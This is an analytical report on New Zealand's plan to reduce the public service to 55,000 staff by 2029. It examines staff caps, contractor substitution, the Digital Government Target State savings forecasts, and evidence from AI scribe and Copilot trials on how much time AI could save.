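The New Zealand Treasury expected the 2024 savings to remove 3,800 full-time-equivalent posts, most of them vacancies or back-office jobs. This is good but limited evidence for the ministers' premise, since it suggests that chief executives mostly looked for savings where ministers wanted.

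Abolishing a vacant post frees the money set aside for it but does not bring the government closer to the 55,000 target, which is based on the number of employees. The new ministry MCERT, for example, can save money by removing some of its 365 vacant roles without reducing its headcount.

The number of employees fell after the cuts, then partly recovered. Poole, writing on the right-leaning site Kiwiblog, pointed out that by June 2026 the public service was only 312 people, or 0.5 per cent, smaller than when the coalition took over. Poole accused Labour and the Greens of misleading voters by claiming that the government had decimated the public service, and National of misleading them by claiming to have disciplined it.

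Staff numbers recovered largely because ministers funded new work. *Achieving Fiscal Savings and Reducing Spend on Contractors and Consultants*, an early Public Service Commission briefing to Willis, explained that the size of the workforce depends on what governments decide to fund in each Budget. Willis could cut a department's baseline by 7 per cent in one Budget, but the department would grow again if ministers gave it new programmes in the next.

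It is harder to say whether the 2024 cuts spared the front line. The government clearly intended them to, and the Public Service Commission's March briefing, *Preserving frontline service quality during fiscal restraint* (2024), repeated that intention. But two months before the Budget, the Commission was still working on the information Willis needed to assess the effects on the workforce. There was also no agreed definition of a front-line job, so nobody could have checked the result precisely.

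### What a staff cap adds to a budget limit

For years officials had told the government that it didn't need a staff cap. They advised in the same early briefing that budgets were the most effective way to make the public service more efficient. The Public Service Commission's *Public Service Workforce Data December Quarterly Update*, from the 2023/24 financial year, said much the same about slowing the growth in staff. The Public Service Association's *Nicola Willis urged to heed sensible advice of the Public Service Commission* quotes another briefing, in which the Commission told Willis that it did not recommend "blunt instruments (i.e. caps or hiring freezes)" for moving resources to where they were most needed. The union added that the Commission had warned of perverse outcomes, such as a shortage of the resources and capability the government needs. The union also used the advice to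 attack percentage budget cuts, which the Commission had supported.

Officials prefer budgets because a cap limits the number of staff regardless of what they cost. Suppose a call-centre worker costs $70,000 a year and a senior manager costs $200,000. A department that has to save $2 million a year can cut ten managers or about 29 call-centre workers, so it has a good reason to consider cutting managers. If it has to cut ten posts instead, it can meet the target equally well with ten call-centre workers or ten managers. Managers decide which jobs go, and a cap gives them less reason than a budget does to cut their own.

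A staff cap also applies regardless of who pays for the jobs. Fees and levies fund some of departments' work, such as processing visas, so cutting those jobs saves taxpayers little or nothing. A tax investigator at Inland Revenue may bring in far more than their salary, but under a cap each one hired still has to be offset by one fewer post elsewhere. The same applies to a safety regulator whose industry would gladly pay for another inspector, and leaving that job empty could lead to an accident that the inspector would have prevented.

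Britain's finance minister, Rachel Reeves, set out to save 15 per cent of civil service budgets, worth £1.5 billion to £2 billion, but, unlike New Zealand, chose not to set a target for staff numbers. Thomas agreed with that choice in *Rachel Reeves's civil service cuts must be a spur for reform*, written for the Institute for Government, a London think tank that generally favours civil service reform. Thomas did not oppose the cuts themselves.

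There is still a decent case for New Zealand's target, based mostly on the 2024 cuts. If ministers keep undoing their budget cuts by funding new work, a staff cap restrains ministers as well as departments. Recent Budgets created about 2,400 roles, which are simply extra staff if the only limit is on spending. The target means the government has to offset them by removing as many existing posts, so a minister who proposes a new programme has to consider where its staff will come from.

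A single number also makes the government's intention clear. A chief executive can hope that the next Budget will restore lost funding, but a published figure that the Commission measures every quarter is harder to wait out. Roche noted that governments had tried to stop programmes before, with little success, so a limit that forces agencies to choose may work better than asking them to do less. The Commission had advised against caps before Roche became commissioner, which may partly explain why its view changed.

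These arguments support combining a cap with budget cuts more strongly than they support a cap alone. The government is doing both in most departments. A chief executive there who loses 12 per cent of the budget will probably have to cut staff anyway, so the cap changes little. The cap matters most in the departments that keep their full budgets, where it is the only limit.

### Hiring contractors to replace employees

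The best-known problem with staff caps is that departments can get around them by hiring contractors, who aren't counted as staff. For example, a department might have 1,000 employees who cost $110,000 each. If ministers cap it at 900 employees but don't cut its budget, it has $11 million to spare and the work of 100 people to cover. It can stop doing that work, automate it, or pay contractors. If contractors cost 50 per cent more than employees, the $11 million would pay for about 67. The department would then have 10 per cent fewer staff and the same spending, and about a third of the 100 employees' work would go undone.

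The department can hire these contractors only if it still has the $11 million. If ministers had also cut its budget to $99 million, it would have to cut more employees to pay for any contractors. This is the main reason to expect agencies to replace fewer employees with contractors under this plan than under a staff cap alone.

According to Tilo, Cabinet papers for the plan included a warning to ministers that a tight cap might lead agencies to bring in more contractors and consultants, and that savings from AI and digital technology could be slow to arrive. The two risks make each other worse. If a department cuts staff because it expects new software and the software is late, it has fewer people to do the same work.

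The exempt departments are in the same position as the department in the example. In October the Commission asked chief executives to model cuts in which each department took an equal share. For Corrections, a 15 per cent cut would mean losing about 1,700 of its 11,100 staff while keeping its whole budget. At the average cost of a post, that would free roughly $180 million a year. Prison officers would be difficult to replace with contractors, but technology staff, trainers or project managers would be much easier. The ministers could prevent this by taking the money back, but they have promised not to cut those budgets.

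The government's one other safeguard is a limit on contractor spending. Departments and Crown entities spent $2.16 billion from their operating budgets on contractors and consultants in 2022/23, according to a July reply from the New Zealand Treasury (2026) to a member of the public. The Public Service Commission says the government expected them to spend no more than about $1.2 billion in 2025/26. If ministers keep enforcing a ceiling like that, departments will have much less room to replace employees with contractors.

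The ceiling covers operating spending, though, and departments can also pay contractors from the capital budgets that fund new computer systems. Poole puts total spending on consultants at $655 million in 2025/26, up 7.2 per cent in a year, while the Commission's operating figure for departments is $442 million. The difference is probably capital spending. If so, the people building the shared systems and AI tools could fall outside both the staff cap and the contractor ceiling. That might be sensible, since the work is temporary and needs specialist skills, but it would also make the public service look smaller than it is during the transformation.

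Whether replacing employees with contractors wastes money depends on how much more contractors cost. Australia's federal government has been relying less on consultants, contractors and labour hire, and its *Budget Paper No. 4* estimates that this has saved A$4.7 billion since the October 2022 Budget. The estimate may be generous because the government is assessing its own policy, but it suggests that replacing contractors with employees can save a lot. If so, a cap that pushes departments towards contractors would cost money.

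New Zealand's ministers don't seem to have asked for advice on how cutting staff compares with other savings, such as spending less on contractors. A member of the public asked the Treasury for any such advice it had given Willis. The Treasury replied that it held none, and pointed out that the government had already cut contractor spending substantially.

### The staff cap that began in 2009

The National-led government elected in 2008 introduced an earlier staff cap in 2009, and Labour's Cabinet agreed to remove it in May 2018. The Public Service Commission's *Information request regarding contractors and consultants* (2026) explains that the cap covered "core government administration", apparently a narrower group than the whole public service, and that officials regularly reported the number of positions in that group to ministers. Removing the cap also ended the annual reports on it,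 with effect from June 2017.

At first sight, the cap seems to have worked very well. The public service grew by 0.9 per cent a year between 2008 and 2017, almost exactly the period of the cap, and by 6.6 per cent a year over the next four years.

But the cap ended when the government changed. The National-led government had also held down spending, while Labour wanted the state to do more and funded it, and then Covid arrived. Departments with much larger budgets would have hired more people anyway, although a cap might have pushed some of that money towards contractors. The staff numbers alone can't separate the effect of the cap from that of the budgets.

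The earlier cap was looser than the new target. Departments still grew by about 8 per cent over the nine years, whereas they now have to shrink by 14 per cent in three. The cap only slowed growth, which is much easier than shrinking departments, and the government of the time also wanted slower growth. Even so, by the end many people shared the view Boston described, that the public service was too small.

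It is harder to tell whether departments hired contractors to get around the earlier cap, because the comparisons that ministers and officials now make start with spending in 2022/23, long after the cap ended. Departments still spent heavily on contractors that year, so caps are not the only reason they use them.

Later changes in staffing and contractor spending fit the officials' view that money matters more than caps. Public sector spending on contractors and consultants fell by $274 million, or 13 per cent, in the year to June 2024, Inside Government reported, while the number of public servants barely changed. Both fell the following year, and both rose in the year to June 2026 as ministers funded new work. Staff numbers and contractor spending should have moved in opposite directions if departments had mainly been swapping one for the other.

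Some departments probably replaced contractors with employees in 2023/24, when the government was pressing them to spend less on contractors. The Commission's quarterly update for that year listed this shift among the things that could affect the size of the workforce. A cap on employees could easily do the opposite and lead departments to replace employees with contractors. In departments with protected budgets, such as Corrections and Oranga Tamariki, falling staff numbers and rising contractor bills would be a sign that the cap was moving work off the payroll without saving money.

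## What the government means by more AI

Willis told public bodies to treat AI as "a basic expectation", but neither she nor Goldsmith explained what an agency has to do to meet it. This matters because technology has to do at least some of the work of 8,700 people, and some kinds save far more labour than others.

In the speech 1News quoted, Willis grouped this expectation with moving payroll and other systems to the cloud, which a department can do without AI. In their joint statement for the National Party, the ministers also wrote about "AI and other digital tools" and gave no separate figure for the jobs AI would replace.

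### Four kinds of technology

A single benefit application could involve four different technologies. The case manager might ask a general assistant to draft a letter, use a transcription tool to record the interview, leave the decision to an automated system, and keep the file on a platform that several departments share.

General assistants, such as Microsoft's Copilot, answer questions, summarise documents and draft text. Goldsmith uses Copilot to find arguments for and against a proposal, according to The Spinoff's *Nicola Willis cuts jobs, loves AI, hates NZ First* (2026), and Willis said her own staff had used AI tools "to great effect". An assistant saves many people a little time each, which is hard to turn into job cuts. If 20 analysts each save 5 per cent of their week, they save the equivalent of one full-time job, but no analyst becomes unnecessary. To cut a job, a manager has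 to remove one analyst and divide that person's work among the other 19.

Other tools each do one task. Health New Zealand has used AI to assess the risks of surgery, and the Ministry for Primary Industries has used it to monitor cameras on fishing vessels, according to RNZ's *New Zealand public services reveal details about their AI use* (2025). eHealthNews.nz reported that ACC, the state accident insurer, has used AI to transcribe calls. The time these tools save is easier to measure, because a manager can time the task before and after. They can also remove most of a job that consists mainly of one such task, such as watching footage from fishing boats.

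Systems that decide cases apply rules to a person's circumstances without an official making the decision. At the end of May, Parliament passed a law that opened the way to automated decisions on welfare benefits, which the PSA union criticised in *Government Cuts* (2026). These systems could save the most labour per case, but they don't necessarily use AI. For example, a program that changes a payment when someone turns 65 needs only a date of birth and a fixed rule.

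The last kind is consolidating ordinary computer systems, such as replacing a dozen payroll systems with one. In August 2026 the Government Digital Delivery Agency (GDDA), which leads government technology, added Workday to its Marketplace, an online list of suppliers it has vetted (Tarre, 2026, *Workday joins New Zealand government digital marketplace*). Workday sells personnel and finance software. Savings come from buying fewer licences, negotiating fewer contracts and employing fewer people to maintain duplicate systems.

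Officials expect a saving of this kind, $160 million, from standard back-office systems, but the Public Service Commission told Goldsmith in April that it would take ten years to achieve. If the saving were spread evenly, only $64 million would fall within four years, less than 3 per cent of the $2.4 billion.

### The Digital Government Target State

The government's most detailed technology plan, the Digital Government Target State, is mainly about consolidation. Cabinet endorsed it in December 2025, five months before Willis's speech. Judith Collins, then minister for both the public service and digitising government, set it out in a Cabinet paper released as the Public Service Commission's *Driving Down the Cost of Digital in Government* (2026).

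Officials had found that agencies ran dozens of back-office systems, often bought the same technology separately, and asked people for information that another agency already held. Forty-six agencies had plans in 2024 to invest a combined $13 billion in technology, which officials called unaffordable.

Under the Target State, agencies form "clusters" that share platforms. Clusters can overlap, since an agency might share a personnel system with one group and a case management system with another. Common systems could cover the whole government, while specialist ones might serve only a few agencies. Agencies can share systems without merging, which makes clusters a less disruptive alternative to the departmental mergers Willis wants.

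The public would deal with the government through an app, which officials launched in December 2025. It is meant to hold digital credentials, such as a driver licence, and give access to services from several agencies. Collins also promised three new flagship services for "AI-enabled access to information and services", which would combine the work of different agencies. Improving access is the clearest role for AI in the Target State, and it concerns how people reach the government more than how many staff work there.

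Collins set four targets for June 2028:

- ten clusters underway
- two million downloads of the app
- four million digital identity credentials issued
- a 15 per cent reduction in agencies' planned technology investment.

People had downloaded the app 35,000 times by 2 April 2026. Reaching two million downloads by June 2028 would take about 73,000 a month from then on, compared with roughly 10,000 a month before. Demand could rise sharply once people can store their driver licences in the app, so the target could still be met.

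Under the Target State, individual agencies also lose control of technology purchases. The Government Chief Digital Officer leads decisions on investment and procurement, and the ministers of finance and digitising government can jointly veto proposals that don't fit the Target State. The GDDA, which supports the officer, sits within the Public Service Commission and had about 180 full-time-equivalent staff in April. Roche, who backed the 2029 staffing date, was then both Public Service Commissioner and acting chief digital officer, which put him in charge of the technology meant to make that date possible.

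Central control was still weak several months later. Adrian Littlewood, a former chief executive of Auckland Airport, led a rapid review of digital delivery for Roche and found that the GDDA had limited influence over major decisions on funding, design and procurement (Mitchell, 2026, *Sir Brian Roche says digital delivery system needs reset*). In November the Commission proposed cutting nearly 30 per cent of the GDDA's roles and having it advise other agencies instead of delivering services, News Wire reported.

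The officer's authority was also narrower than Willis's phrase "all public entities" suggests. In April officials were still seeking a formal direction to bring selected Crown entities under the new rules. Until ministers issue one, bodies such as Health New Zealand can choose whether to follow the Target State.

### How much the Target State could save, and when

Officials forecast the total savings at years three, seven and ten. They dated year three to mid-2028, so year seven falls in mid-2032 and year ten in mid-2035.

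| By the end of | Low forecast | High forecast | Share of ten-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year three (mid-2028) | $200m | $330m | 5–6% |
| Year seven (mid-2032) | $2.3bn | $3.7bn | 62–63% |
| Year ten (mid-2035) | $3.7bn | $5.9bn | 100% |

The staff target is due in mid-2029, one year into the steep part of this forecast. If the savings between years three and seven were spread evenly, agencies would have made about a fifth of the ten-year total by then. Officials expect the savings to build gradually, so the actual share would probably be smaller.

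Collins told Cabinet that savings in the first three years would come mostly from avoided costs, meaning money agencies had planned to spend and now won't. Suppose a department planned to buy a $20 million payroll system and instead joins a shared one for $5 million. It has avoided $15 million of spending, but its current payroll team costs as much as before. And if no Budget had yet provided the $20 million, the government has no money to take back.

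These early savings are money that departments were never given for computer systems, so departments can't use it to pay staff. The savings therefore won't help much with the baseline cuts, which reduce departments' operating budgets by about $605 million in total by mid-2028.

Clusters need investment before they can replace much labour. In November 2025, officials told Collins that they expected to bring business cases to the 2027 Budget and that such cases can take up to 18 months to develop. The target is to have ten clusters underway, though not necessarily complete, by June 2028. A department that joins a cluster in 2028 might have a shared system working by mid-2029, but it would have to cut many of its posts before then.

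General assistants are much quicker to install. The PSA union says the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) gave it a day's notice before switching on Copilot in May 2025. The government can therefore introduce these assistants almost immediately, but they save only a little time at once. The other technology has much larger forecast savings, most of which would arrive after the staff target is due.

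### The model behind the forecast

The savings forecast began with a model that the accounting firm PwC built for the chief digital officer. The Public Service Commission later released slides describing an early version, along with advice to Collins.

The model takes agencies' technology spending and planned investment and applies an assumed percentage saving to each type of spending. It groups 46 agencies into 15 clusters, each with one platform for common functions such as personnel and finance. The modellers assumed a 50 per cent saving on centralised systems such as servers and storage. They also assumed that agencies would carry out the whole plan and have the capital to do it.

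The spending data came from a 2024 survey that not every agency answered. The responses were anonymous, so the modellers couldn't tell which agencies were missing or what share of the public service the data covered. Agencies reported their spending in brackets, and the modellers used the midpoint of each. For example, an agency that chose a bracket of $10 million to $50 million would count as spending $30 million, even if it spent $12 million.

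The modellers thought the data was "significantly understated" because some agencies were missing, and they described their approach as conservative. They were probably right about the missing agencies, but using midpoints could make the estimate too high if most agencies spend near the bottom of their bracket. The percentages matter at least as much as the data, and many of them were based on the judgement of specialists at the Department of Internal Affairs.

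The modellers conceded that their values "may seem aggressive" compared with programmes abroad, but argued that New Zealand seemed to have more duplication to remove. They cited a report by the New Zealand Initiative, a think tank, which found that the country has unusually many ministers, portfolios and departments. This is indirect evidence at best, because several portfolios can share one department and one payroll system.

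Officials changed the model after PwC handed it over, and used their own version for the Cabinet paper. The Commission warned that the slides might not match the published figures. It also said the model did not independently validate the data officials had supplied. PwC's involvement therefore gives the $3.7 billion to $5.9 billion forecast less support than it might seem to.

The modellers called their results "indicative only" and recommended that officials repeat the analysis with the original data, in which the agencies were identifiable. Officials were more confident in their advice to ministers, telling Collins in November 2025 that work on the merger that created MCERT had "tested and confirmed the validity of the model". But the new ministry didn't exist yet, so they could only have compared the model with another estimate, not with actual savings.

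There are better reasons to expect that sharing systems would save some money. The government already buys technology centrally for more than 330 public bodies, and the Commission estimates that this saved $104 million in 2024/25 on spending of about $1.1 billion. Former chief digital officers from Singapore, Estonia and the United Kingdom also supported the new direction. But the forecast is too rough to show how much sharing would save, or how many posts departments could cut as a result.

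AI contributes little to the savings forecast. The savings Collins listed come from dropping or reducing projects, buying in bulk, and maintaining fewer systems with fewer technology functions. If AI lets departments employ fewer policy analysts or case managers, those savings would need a separate estimate.

### AI guidance without a strategy

Ten days after the May announcement, a member of the public asked the Public Service Commission for its papers on AI strategy, procurement, contracts, pilots and commercial partnerships. The Commission refused on 29 June, saying that it held no such information and that there was "no specific AI Strategy for the Public Service" (Public Service Commission, *Official Information Act Request*, 2026). The national AI strategy, which MBIE produced, is aimed at the private sector.

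The Commission probably had more material on AI than its refusal suggests. It had described its AI work to Goldsmith in April, and the same reply mentions a finished pilot of an AI chatbot for government websites. Whoever handled the request may have read it narrowly. A narrow reading is less likely to explain the statement that no strategy exists, because an agency would know if it had one. That statement also fits the thin modelling of AI in the papers RNZ obtained.

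The government has several documents about using AI. The Public Service AI Framework, from January 2025, sets out six areas of work, including human accountability, staff skills and public trust. Guidance on generative AI, which produces text and images, followed in February 2025. A toolkit also helps agencies plan and manage AI projects.

These guidelines are voluntary. According to The Spinoff's *The government is betting on AI. Has it done the maths?*, Goldsmith rejected a suggestion that the government should set rules before the AI transformation began. In Australia, by contrast, every federal department has a chief AI officer.

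The closest thing the government has to a plan for more AI is the Government Chief Digital Officer's *Public Service AI Work Programme*, which Collins agreed to in late 2025 and which runs to 2027. It lists 15 initiatives, including a central store of AI tools and standards, a laboratory to develop uses that several agencies can copy, a safe environment for trials, a method for checking that systems are reliable, training for executives and other staff, and an annual event.

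These are sensible ways to help agencies that want to use AI but lack the skills or confidence. None of the 15 deliverables specifies a number of posts, an amount of money or a list of work that AI should take over. The programme predates the 55,000 target, so Collins could hardly have designed it to deliver the cuts. Roche's call in April for a more aggressive approach suggests he thought the existing one was not enough.

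One department, MBIE, dropped its draft AI policy in March 2026 so that it could "normalise" AI and manage it through its existing technology controls, according to Pennington (2026), in *MBIE abandons AI policy in same month AI expansion recommended*. It had received almost 90 submissions on the draft from staff and the PSA. Staff had raised concerns about risk assessment, training and Māori control over Māori data. MBIE didn't tell them it had abandoned the policy.

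In the same month, seven people at MBIE tried using Copilot to draft ministers' replies to letters from the public. The assessment, carried out with Victoria University, found significant gains in efficiency as long as people reviewed the drafts. Copilot sometimes made things up, went outside the minister's portfolio or used the wrong tone. Most reviewers accepted the first draft or made only minor edits, which the assessors said increased the risk of errors.

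Seven people are too few to show how much time a whole ministry would save. The light editing is still a concern because the time saved depends partly on it. Checking every fact in a letter takes up some of the time Copilot saved, but without those checks a mistake may go out in the minister's name.

The assessors also recommended that new staff work without AI for their first six months, so that they learn the job well enough to check its output. They recommended extending AI to "all common processes" within 12 to 24 months, and considering it for briefings and drafts of Cabinet papers. MBIE told Pennington that these recommendations were not its own and didn't say whether it had accepted them. By December MBIE was using ministers' letters to test AI agents, which can carry out several steps of a task without a new instruction for each.

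### What agencies use AI for

The best overall picture comes from a yearly survey in which agencies list their "use cases", the purposes for which they use or plan to use AI. The figures below come from the Government Chief Digital Officer's *Full results* for 2024 and *cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)* for 2025, and from the Government Digital Delivery Agency's survey of the same name for 2026.

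| Survey | Organisations reporting uses | Uses reported | Uses in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 37 | 108 | 15 |
| 2025 | 70 | 272 | 55 |
| 2026 | 59 | 545 | 167 |

The 2025 results were the latest the Commission could point to in June 2026, so they were probably the latest ministers had when they wrote the plan. They give some support to Willis's complaint that departments were slow. Seventy organisations had only 55 uses in operation between them, and the other 217 uses were at earlier stages such as planning and testing.

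In 2025 agencies typically used AI to search large collections of documents, detect patterns and anomalies, automate repetitive steps, and summarise data. Most uses supported internal functions such as administration, data, communications and strategy, the back-office work where ministers want to find savings. Only a small percentage served the public directly.

The number of operational uses had tripled by the 2026 survey, although fewer organisations took part. More than half of reported uses supported public-facing services directly or indirectly. Agencies still named staff skills, cost and security as the main barriers, but for the first time they reported that the barriers had fallen significantly. The complaint that the public service is "scared of AI" was therefore already becoming outdated.

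The number of uses is a poor guide to how much work AI does, because an assistant that 9,000 people use every day could count the same as a tool that one team opens once a month. Agencies named "financial savings" among the benefits in the Government Digital Delivery Agency's *cross-agency AI survey* (2026), but the published highlights give no amounts. They also leave out the hours saved and the number of posts agencies no longer need, and the 55,000 target depends on those two figures.

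### The AI note-taker in emergency departments

Willis gave the example of an AI "scribe" in hospital emergency departments. The scribe, Heidi, records a consultation and drafts the clinical notes, referral letters and follow-up summaries, which the doctor checks and confirms. Health New Zealand first piloted it at hospitals in Hawke's Bay and Whanganui in 2025.

Ten clinicians at Hawke's Bay used the Heidi AI scribe over two months, eHealthNews.nz reported. Average documentation time fell from about 17 minutes per patient to just over four, according to *Heidi AI scribe to ease paperwork in all emergency departments* (Hipolito, 2025). An assessment of both pilots found that after-hours administration fell by 81 per cent and doctors saw an average of one extra patient per shift, according to RNZ's *AI scribe cuts after-hours admin in hospital EDs, trial finds* (2025).

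The AI scribe spread quickly. McBeth (2026) reports that by March 2026 every public emergency department had it, 1,250 clinicians were using it, and Health New Zealand planned to add more than 1,000 licences, mostly for mental health teams. In a survey at Middlemore Hospital in Auckland after one month, 80 per cent of staff reported better productivity or efficiency and 84 per cent said it had improved their well-being at work, according to Digital Watch's *Every emergency department in New Zealand now uses AI scribes*.

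The pilots provide limited evidence. Ten clinicians is a small group, and people who join a pilot may be keener on the technology than their colleagues. eHealthNews.nz (2025) reported that the company that installs Heidi in New Zealand supported the Hawke's Bay pilot. RNZ (2025) reported that some clinicians called for a more effective evaluation before relying on the benefits. Preiksaitis, of Stanford University's emergency medicine department, wrote in a 2026 study that objective evidence on scribes in emergency departments was limited and that earlier reports covered short periods with low adoption.

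Even if the figures are right, doctors used only part of the time saved to treat more people. Saving 13 minutes on each of ten patients would free more than two hours in a shift, yet doctors saw one extra patient. They presumably used the rest to give each patient more attention and to go home on time, which would explain the fall in after-hours work. Both are worth having, but neither reduces the hospital's wage bill. In a later phase, managers at Hawke's Bay tried to get more appointments from the time saved by asking clinicians to complete four additional first appointments each month.

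Health New Zealand's staff are also outside the 55,000 target. Even if the scribe let hospitals manage with 100 fewer doctors, the core public service would not shrink, and the government wants hospitals to treat more patients anyway. Willis's example is good evidence that AI can improve a public service, but it doesn't show AI replacing the kind of job she plans to cut.

The nearest equivalents in the core public service are probably social workers at Oranga Tamariki, probation officers at Corrections and case managers at the Ministry of Social Development, who also have to write up what people tell them. An AI scribe might save them a lot of time. But ministers have promised to protect front-line staff like these, so they would probably spend the time saved with families and offenders, and the workforce would not shrink.

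## Whether AI can do the work of the staff removed

For 55,000 public servants to do the work that almost 64,000 did in December 2025, AI and shared systems have to take over whatever work departments can't drop. This is the third premise of the government's case, and the hardest to test because AI is improving quickly. To close the whole gap alone, AI would need to save each public servant about an hour a day. British civil servants who tried Microsoft's Copilot in 2024 and early 2025 reported saving 19 to 26 minutes a day, using much weaker models than are available now.

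### From a capable model to a removed job

A department has to get through five steps before AI can replace an employee:

1. AI can do a task, such as drafting a reply to a letter, to an acceptable standard.
2. Using it saves time, even after people have written the instructions and checked and corrected the result.
3. Staff use that time to finish more of the department's work, or finish the same work in fewer hours.
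4. The department spends less as a result, which makes the gain a "cashable saving".
5. The department removes a post, and the remaining staff can still do all the work.

Some of the time AI saves can go to other work, which reduces the number of posts a department can cut. Suppose 40 people spend half their time drafting replies to letters, and AI cuts the drafting time by 60 per cent. That frees the equivalent of 12 posts. If checking the drafts takes up a third of the time saved, the equivalent of 8 posts is left. If staff then spend half of that on fuller replies and an old backlog, the department could cut 4 posts.

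If AI saves 40 people who handle letters a tenth of their time, whether the government can cut four posts depends on how it organises the work. If all 40 work in one office, four can leave and the other 36 can share the letters. If they work in pairs in 20 departments, each pair saves only a fifth of one person's time, and no department can cut a post. This is a good argument for combining AI with mergers and shared services, as ministers intend, because small savings can add up to whole posts in larger teams.

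A department can also save money without removing a post, for example by cancelling a transcription contract. When it does remove posts, its payroll shrinks even if AI doesn't take over the work and people instead wait longer for an answer or the remaining staff work unpaid evenings.

The UK government's *Departmental Efficiency Plans* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It defines a "technical efficiency" as more output for the same input, or the same output for less input, and doesn't count stopping an activity as one. The New Zealand Treasury attributes the Budget's savings to "increases in productivity and greater efficiency", but some of the 2 per cent cuts, such as lower funding for tertiary teaching, wouldn't count as efficiencies under the British definition.

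Junior posts are probably the easiest to replace with AI, because junior staff do much of the routine drafting. The Spinoff reported a concern that graduates may not learn to judge political risk if they no longer draft replies to information requests. A department that gives all of its routine drafting to AI saves money now, but may have too few experienced advisers in ten years.

### How much time AI would have to save

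For 55,000 people to do the work of the 63,657 employed in December 2025 without working longer hours, each has to produce 15.7 per cent more. That means the work has to take 13.6 per cent less time, a saving of 61 minutes per person in a 7.5-hour day.

The requirement changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Work AI must remove | Minutes a day per worker |
|---|---|---|
| The work stays as it was in December 2025 | 13.6% | 61 |
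| Departments also absorb the work of 2,400 newly funded roles | 17.1% | 77 |
| Corrections, Oranga Tamariki and Education keep all their staff | 20.3% | 91 |
| All the savings come from about 34,000 back-office staff | 25.5% | 115 |
| Half of the 8,657 posts were unnecessary | 7.3% | 33 |

The second and third rows start from the June 2026 workforce, which was slightly larger. The minutes in the third and fourth rows apply only to the staff who have to make the savings.

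The first four rows assume that every existing post is necessary, departments keep doing all their current work, and mergers and shared systems save no labour. Ministers never claimed that AI would have to do this much, since they also expected to find surplus posts and end duplication. They haven't estimated the surplus, so nobody can say which row is closest.

These figures are averages over all of a person's work, and AI helps with only some of it. If AI halves the time a task takes, departments would have to use it on 27 per cent of their work to save 13.6 per cent overall. If it saves only a quarter of the time, they would have to use it on 54 per cent of their work, and if it saves 90 per cent, on 15 per cent.

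Policy advice is the office work people most often associate with AI assistants, but policy analysts make up only 5.7 per cent of public servants, according to Allen and colleagues, or about 3,600 people. Even if AI did all their work, about 5,000 more cuts would have to come from larger groups, such as processing staff, case managers, information professionals and managers. Prison officers are also a large group, but a writing assistant can't do much of their job.

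### What governments found when they tried Copilot

In the largest of the trials, reported in the British Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), 20,000 government employees in 12 organisations had Copilot for the last three months of 2024. The 7,115 who answered a survey towards the end reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, which would add up to 13 working days a year. More than a third reported saving over half an hour, while 17 per cent noticed no clear saving. Drafting documents produced the largest savings. Policy teams had trouble using Copilot for questions that needed nuance.

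The average comes from people's own estimates. Respondents chose a range, and analysts used its midpoint, but counted the highest answer, "more than an hour", as 60 minutes. The average therefore could not have reached the 61 minutes New Zealand needs, and the survey may have understated how much time the heaviest users saved.

Other features of the survey probably made the result too high. Only 2 per cent of respondents had never used Copilot, but roughly a fifth of all licence holders hadn't used it in the previous month, so the survey over-represented active users. If the inactive users saved nothing, the average across all licence holders would be nearer 21 minutes. The survey also had no comparison group.

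*An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), from Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, improved on this by surveying 2,535 staff without Copilot as well as 1,716 users. It adjusted for differences in their jobs, personal characteristics and enthusiasm for AI, and estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks.

It is unclear what the 19-minute figure measures. The evaluators reported savings of 26 minutes on searching for information and 25 minutes on writing emails, so 19 minutes can't be the total for the eight tasks unless Copilot slowed people down on some of the others. It may be an average per task, in which case someone who did several of them would save more. But the ministry presents it as the daily saving, and saving 19 minutes on each of the eight tasks would add up to an implausible two and a half hours.

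The ministry gave licences to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, took no measurements before the trial, and relied on self-reports from staff. Only head-office staff took part. Jobcentre staff, who deal with claimants and are the nearest British equivalent of New Zealand's benefit case managers, had no access.

Users often spent the time they saved on project delivery, planning and supporting senior leaders, and the ministry's wage bill stayed the same.

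The most sceptical findings came from a smaller ministry, the Department for Business and Trade. For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), it asked the holders of 1,000 licences to keep a diary of each use for a week, and 32 per cent did. They recorded how long each task took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. If someone didn't use what Copilot produced, or did the task only because Copilot was available, the analysts counted the time as lost. This is a stricter test than asking people for a daily total of time saved, because it counts the extra work that AI creates.

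The time savings were small for most tasks and largest for written ones. Scheduling meetings and generating images took longer with Copilot. Staff made slides more than seven minutes faster on average but had to correct them, according to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*. The evaluators found no evidence that the time saved had raised productivity, and colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement. The colleagues' view is weak evidence because the evaluators interviewed only six of them, and few people would notice if a colleague became 5 per cent more productive.

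Australia's federal government also tested Copilot, and published the results in *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot*. But it has "no intention of using AI to remove jobs", according to a document released by its Department of Finance.

If every New Zealand public servant saved 26 minutes a day, and departments turned all of that time into job cuts, they could remove about 3,700 posts, or 42 per cent of the planned reduction. At 19 minutes a day, they could remove 2,700, or 31 per cent. This estimate is generous because it includes prison officers and assumes that no time is lost between the second and fifth steps.

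None of the three British evaluations tested whether the remaining staff could keep up after cuts like those New Zealand plans. A department could test this by giving several similar teams the same AI tools, cutting some of the teams by 14 per cent, and comparing backlogs and error rates across all of them after a year. Processing offices would suit such a test because they have many teams doing the same work.

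### Newer tools and the work around them

The British trials are also out of date. They tested an assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams when models were far less capable than they are now. Some participants also tried early agents, which had trouble identifying the documents they had used. To reach 61 minutes, the tools of 2029 would have to save 2.3 times as much time as the cross-government trial found, or 3.2 times as much as the Department for Work and Pensions found.

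Gains that large are plausible, at least for some jobs. The best evidence comes from software developers, who adopted AI early and whose output is easy to count. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The average developer submitted 21.2 code changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. New recruits don't explain the increase, because output rose slightly more than average among the 246 developers who were active in both periods. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, so the extra work doesn't seem to have been careless.

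A public service that improved this much could meet the target several times over. The study is also encouraging because ordinary employees of an existing company made the gains in just over a year.

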